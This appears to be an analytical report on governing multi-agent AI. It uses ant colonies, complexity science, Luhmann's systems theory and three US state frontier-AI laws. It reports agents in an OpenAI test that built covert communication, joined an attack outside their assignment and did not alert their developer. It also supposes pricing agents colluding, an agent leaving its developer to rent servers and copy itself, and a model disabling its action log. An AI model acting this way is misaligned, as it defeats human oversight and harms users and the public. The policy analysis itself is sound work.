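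Agents that run on one model are more alike than the ants in a colony. Rock-ant scouts differ in their standards and make different errors. In the threshold model of nest choice, a scout accepts the poor nest about a quarter of the time, but the colony usually moves to the good one because other scouts keep searching. If every scout had the same standard and made the same error, the whole colony would accept the poor nest about a quarter of the time. Mistakes among copies of one AI model may therefore be rare, but nearly every copy would make them, and adding more copies doesn't help. Agents built on different models should do better, unless those models were trained on much the same text.

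A single ant almost never gets the T-shaped load through the slits, whereas a single agent can often do the whole task, so one agent's plan can shape what an entire group does. In the OpenAI case, one agent set up the means of communication and passed its work to a successor, which then gave jobs to hundreds of others, a role no ant has. Investigators of such a group can start with the central agent, which they couldn't do if the behaviour came equally from every member. But someone who gains control of that agent may also control much of the group.

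Agents share a language and can discuss what the group as a whole is doing. An army ant in a circular mill can't tell the others that they are walking in a circle, whereas an agent could, and the others might listen. Groups of agents should therefore be able to escape some traps that kill ants, but they don't always do so. Axios reports that, of the 1,200 agents, only a handful considered telling OpenAI and none did. One of them noted that the attack was outside its assignment, but followed the majority anyway: "peers doing it. We should continue." Language also let the agents pass on their false belief about the grading and organise work that no group of ants could have planned.

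Harvester ants follow rules that selection among colonies has adapted to the desert, but groups of AI agents have not gone through any similar process. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers mostly train and test agents one at a time. There is therefore little reason to expect a pattern that appears in a large group to be useful to the group or to anyone else.

Owners could themselves begin to select among groups of agents. Selection among ant colonies takes many years, but a company could run a thousand teams of pricing agents in a simulated market over a weekend and keep the one that earned the most. The winning team might well be the one best at colluding with its rivals to keep prices high, even though nobody had asked it to.

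## Rules for AI drawn from complexity science and systems theory

Comparing society to an organism is useful to lawmakers if it leads them to a good rule they would otherwise have missed. Several writers have derived rules for AI from complexity science, cell biology and Luhmann's sociology. We can test each rule against a particular danger and ask whether someone who had never heard of the comparison would have a reason to adopt it.

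### Acting before the evidence is complete

In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue that AI systems and their surroundings behave like other complex systems, such as insect colonies and financial markets. New abilities can appear suddenly as models grow, models learn from text that earlier models wrote, and a fault in one widely used model can affect every product built on it. Such a fault may spread too far to stop before regulators understand it. Kolt and colleagues therefore want regulators to be able to act early and on a large scale, to keep revising their rules, and to intervene on less evidence than they normally demand.

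One of their examples is a flawed trading program that many firms use. Suppose the firms have lost €1 million, perhaps because of a fault in the program and perhaps through bad luck. If there is a fault, the total loss will double every day as other programs react to the bad trades, and engineers will need ten days to find and repair it. By then the loss would be €1,024 million. Suspending the program for those ten days would cost €20 million in lost business, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is greater than

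20 / 1,023 ≈ 2 per cent.

If the loss grew by only €1 million a day, a suspension would save €10 million and would not be worthwhile even if regulators were certain of the fault.

Kolt and colleagues argue that the losses from delay can multiply, while the losses from acting early usually just add up. This is their answer to the common objection that precaution gives up the benefits of new technology to avoid harms that may never happen. But regulators have to know which kind of growth they face, and they can't tell early on from the losses alone. For example, a trading program's loss after two days might be €4 million if it was doubling and €3 million if it was growing steadily. Knowing how many other programs respond to its trades would help more, and Kolt and colleagues also treat such connections as central.

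Stock exchanges already act on warning signs without waiting for an explanation. American exchanges normally stop trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent in a day. China introduced similar halts in January 2016 and dropped them within a week, apparently because investors rushed to sell before trading stopped. Kolt and colleagues compare sudden changes in AI to water freezing, but people, unlike water, react to knowing where a threshold is, so announcing one can cause the panic it was supposed to prevent.

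Thresholds for AI abilities have a different problem, which is that abilities can jump sharply from one model to the next. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o3 model solved over 25 per cent, where earlier models had solved 2 per cent. If a new model can gain 23 points, a regulator who wants to act before any model reaches 50 per cent has to act when one reaches 27 per cent.

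Such jumps may be more predictable than they look. If a problem takes ten steps, a model that gets each step right 70 per cent of the time solves about 3 per cent of such problems, and one that gets each step right 87 per cent of the time solves about 25 per cent. Testers who scored the individual steps would see a much smaller proportional change and might have more warning.

Kolt and colleagues' advice to keep revising the rules is sensible, but revision can also weaken them. One of their examples of an adaptable framework is the October 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

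None of this advice depends on AI being like an ant colony. An economist could do the calculation about the trading program, and epidemiologists know from experience why a lockdown works better early in an epidemic. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) similarly argues that governments should reuse what they have learned from managing ecosystems, economies and public health. Complexity science mainly adds a reason to look at connections, which regulators miss if they test one product at a time. Kolt and colleagues criticise the European Union's AI Act for defining systemic risk by effects that are actual or "reasonably foreseeable". A company can fairly answer that it can't guard against effects nobody foresees, but anyone can foresee that a fault in a program used by a thousand firms may affect them all at once.

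### Machines that look for their own energy

*Modelling the Threat from AI* (Hossaini, 2025) takes its rules from biology. Hossaini argues that intelligence alone doesn't make anything act. A virus outside a cell does nothing, whereas a bacterium takes energy from its surroundings, maintains itself and reproduces. He calls a system that can do these things an autonomous agent, and notes that evolution produced such agents long before it produced intelligence. A machine that met this definition could spread like an invasive mussel without being clever, and he considers this a nearer danger than superintelligence.

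Hossaini proposes engineering standards that forbid AI systems from harvesting energy directly from the environment. He also wants energy audits of digital systems, in a "Search for Emergent Agency on the Internet" modelled on the search for radio signals from aliens. If the audits found emergent agency, engineers would contain it as epidemiologists contain an outbreak.

An event in 1988 gives his argument some support. Robert Morris, a Cornell student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and disabled thousands of machines, by a common estimate a tenth of the internet at the time. The program had no intelligence, and it did so much damage largely because Morris had misjudged how often it should copy itself.

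Hossaini's ban would not apply to an AI agent that left its developer's computers and rented its own. Suppose the agent earns $3 an hour by writing software for strangers and pays $2 an hour for a server. It can maintain itself and save up for a copy, but it harvests no energy from the environment, because a cloud company buys the electricity and sells computing power to anyone who pays. Energy audits would probably miss the agent too, because its electricity would be paid for and it would use so little. A thousand copies using one kilowatt each would consume about 8.8 gigawatt-hours a year, less than one part in 50,000 of what the world's data centres used in 2025.

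However, the ban would apply to a solar-powered weather station that uses AI to make forecasts. Energy audits would work better against an agent that stole its computing power. High electricity bills sometimes expose criminals who secretly mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers.

Hossaini could reply that an agent's environment includes the market, and that money is its food. Auditors would then have to follow payments as well as electricity, and cloud companies would have to identify their customers. The US Commerce Department proposed such a rule for foreign customers in January 2024. These checks can be justified without a theory of life, since banks already check their customers to prevent money laundering.

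Epidemiology is more useful in practice. If each infected computer infects three others, an outbreak dies out once more than two-thirds of computers are protected, because each infected computer then infects fewer than one other on average. This assumes the infection keeps using the same route. A capable AI agent could look for another weakness after engineers repair the first, much as OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate in a test designed to keep them apart. How well containment works therefore depends on the agent's intelligence, which Hossaini treats as secondary.

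Computer security teams already isolate infected machines and fix the weakness that let the infection in. Only the ban on harvesting energy depends on Hossaini's definition of life, and that rule fits today's AI worst, because people build and power the systems that run language models.

### Making companies examine themselves

Luhmann's theory leads to a different kind of rule. If the economy reacts to everything in terms of payments, lawmakers can't make it respond to something else simply by passing a law. Teubner concluded in *Substantive and Reflexive Elements in Modern Law* (1983) that lawmakers should try to make other parts of society examine and regulate themselves, an approach he called reflexive law.

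Teubner explains the idea with contracts. Under what he calls formal law, a court asks only whether the two sides agreed. Under substantive law, lawmakers or judges set some of the terms themselves, for example a minimum wage. Under reflexive law, they try to give the two sides equal bargaining power and then let them agree on whatever they like. Collective bargaining is his best example, since the law sets out who may negotiate and how, but mostly leaves the wage to unions and employers. Within a company, he wants procedures that force managers to deal with how their decisions affect outsiders.

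The sociologist Helmut Willke developed a related idea called context steering, in which a government shapes the conditions under which others steer themselves. According to *Irritation Design* (Mölders, 2021), Willke hoped that organisations would come to see themselves as part of one another's environment and limit their own choices accordingly. A chemical company, for example, might stop using a profitable process that ruined the water farms downstream relied on.

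Luhmann was sceptical of reflexive law. In *Einige Probleme mit „reflexivem Recht“* he pointed out that law is a closed system too, and that closed systems can regulate only themselves. If he was right, a duty to reflect is no more certain to work than a direct order. A company might respond by opening a compliance department that writes reports, without changing how the rest of the company works.

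A simpler reason to ask companies to examine themselves is that they know their products better than any inspector does. Since 1997, American seafood processors have had to identify where their production could go wrong and write a plan to prevent it, which inspectors then check. That rule can be justified without a theory of society, but Teubner's theory adds a warning about when self-regulation fails. He found that the approach had done less well in consumer protection than in labour law, and he thought it would fail wherever power and information remain too unequal.

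### Three state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 show what self-examination could mean for AI. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. The main duties apply to companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million.

Each of these laws is mostly reflexive in Teubner's sense. California's statute, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework that explains how it identifies dangerous abilities and responds to them. The company chooses its own thresholds. New York requires much the same. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit from 2028, but NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the auditors check whether companies comply with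 their own standards.

The laws also contain direct commands, mostly about information. Developers have to report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), within 72 hours in New York. Both states shorten this to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Both also forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. New York goes further by requiring a large developer to file an ownership statement before it develops or operates a frontier model there, and to help pay for the office that supervises it.

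New York's original law contained a much stronger command, prohibiting large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also required independent audits. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended version dropped both. California's bill had also lost its audit requirement, one of the changes made to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Lawmakers were therefore able to write direct commands but gave them up in negotiation, so politics explains their removal better than the limits of law do.

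Suppose engineers at a large developer discover that, during ordinary work, a model switched off a log of its actions. California and New York both count this kind of deception as a critical safety incident if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The company first decides whether it does, and if so, has to report the incident. What happens to the model depends largely on the company's framework. The company has to suspend the model if it promised in the framework to do so, but if it promised only that a committee would discuss the matter, it just has to hold that discussion.

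The duty on developers to follow their own frameworks rewards vague ones, because a company that promises very little can hardly break its promises. Publication partly counters this by letting customers, journalists and rival companies compare what each developer has promised.

Illinois's auditors may also help, since they must be independent and the developer must give them all the material they need. But DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted reports. The developer also hires the auditor, as banks hired the agencies that rated their mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

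The fines are small for companies of this size. New York and Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, according to DWT and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). That is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

The framework also lacks a counterpart to the union in Teubner's comparison with collective bargaining. Employers take a union seriously because its members can strike, but people whom a dangerous model might harm have no part in writing the framework and little they can withhold as leverage. California's protection for whistleblowers partly corrects this by strengthening the position of employees who object.

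These laws also handle slowly accumulating harm poorly. California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. A gradual loss of influence by millions of people wouldn't count. Neither law requires anyone to examine how different companies' agents behave together. Each developer assesses its own models, and companies that only use other developers' models are exempt. If ten retailers' pricing agents learned to keep prices high, these laws wouldn't require anyone to report it. Kolt and colleagues' attention to connections would help here.

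Their advice to keep revising the rules would also help. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If developers found a way to train equally capable models with a third of the computation, a model that would have taken 2 × 10²⁶ operations would no longer be covered. A state department has to recommend updates every year, but lawmakers removed the attorney general's power to change the definition by regulation. New York gave its financial regulator broad power to make rules, so it may be able to respond faster.

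### Can a government command an economy?

As Mölders explains, Luhmann accepted that governments can forbid things or make them expensive, and so change which options are attractive to companies. But he argued that companies then respond in their own way, and some may go bankrupt. A government can still get much of what it wants without controlling all the consequences, so Luhmann's view doesn't imply that society cannot be steered or that strict rules for AI would be pointless.

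The Montreal Protocol shows how much a direct command can achieve. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments agreed on the treaty in September 1987, before scientists had settled what caused that loss, so they acted early, in Kolt and colleagues' sense.

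The Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to halve their production and use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, rather than relying on chemical companies to examine themselves. It also restricted trade with countries that refused to join. Its members could tighten the limits on listed chemicals without negotiating a new treaty. In 1990 they decided to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996. They also set up a fund to help poorer countries switch to substitutes. The world has now eliminated about 99 per cent of the chemicals the treaty controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 state by around 2040.

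Atmospheric measurements let inspectors check compliance with the CFC ban without having to trust the companies. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again. Regulators have no comparable way to measure what happens inside an AI company, so the state laws depend heavily on the companies' own reports.

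Leaded petrol is a less encouraging success. Workers who made the lead additive died of poisoning in 1924, but the United States didn't begin to phase out leaded petrol until the 1970s, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021. The long delay fits Luhmann's view that society can be slow to respond to a danger, but the eventual ban counts against the idea that governments can't respond at all.

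A command about AI would be harder to write than one about CFCs, which an inspector can measure in tonnes. A court would have had to decide what New York's "unreasonable risk" meant. Lawmakers could avoid this difficulty with more specific rules, such as forbidding a developer to let a model change the software that monitors it, or requiring that named employees be able to shut the model down within a minute. An inspector could check compliance with either rule in an afternoon, and a developer couldn't satisfy it by writing a vaguer framework.
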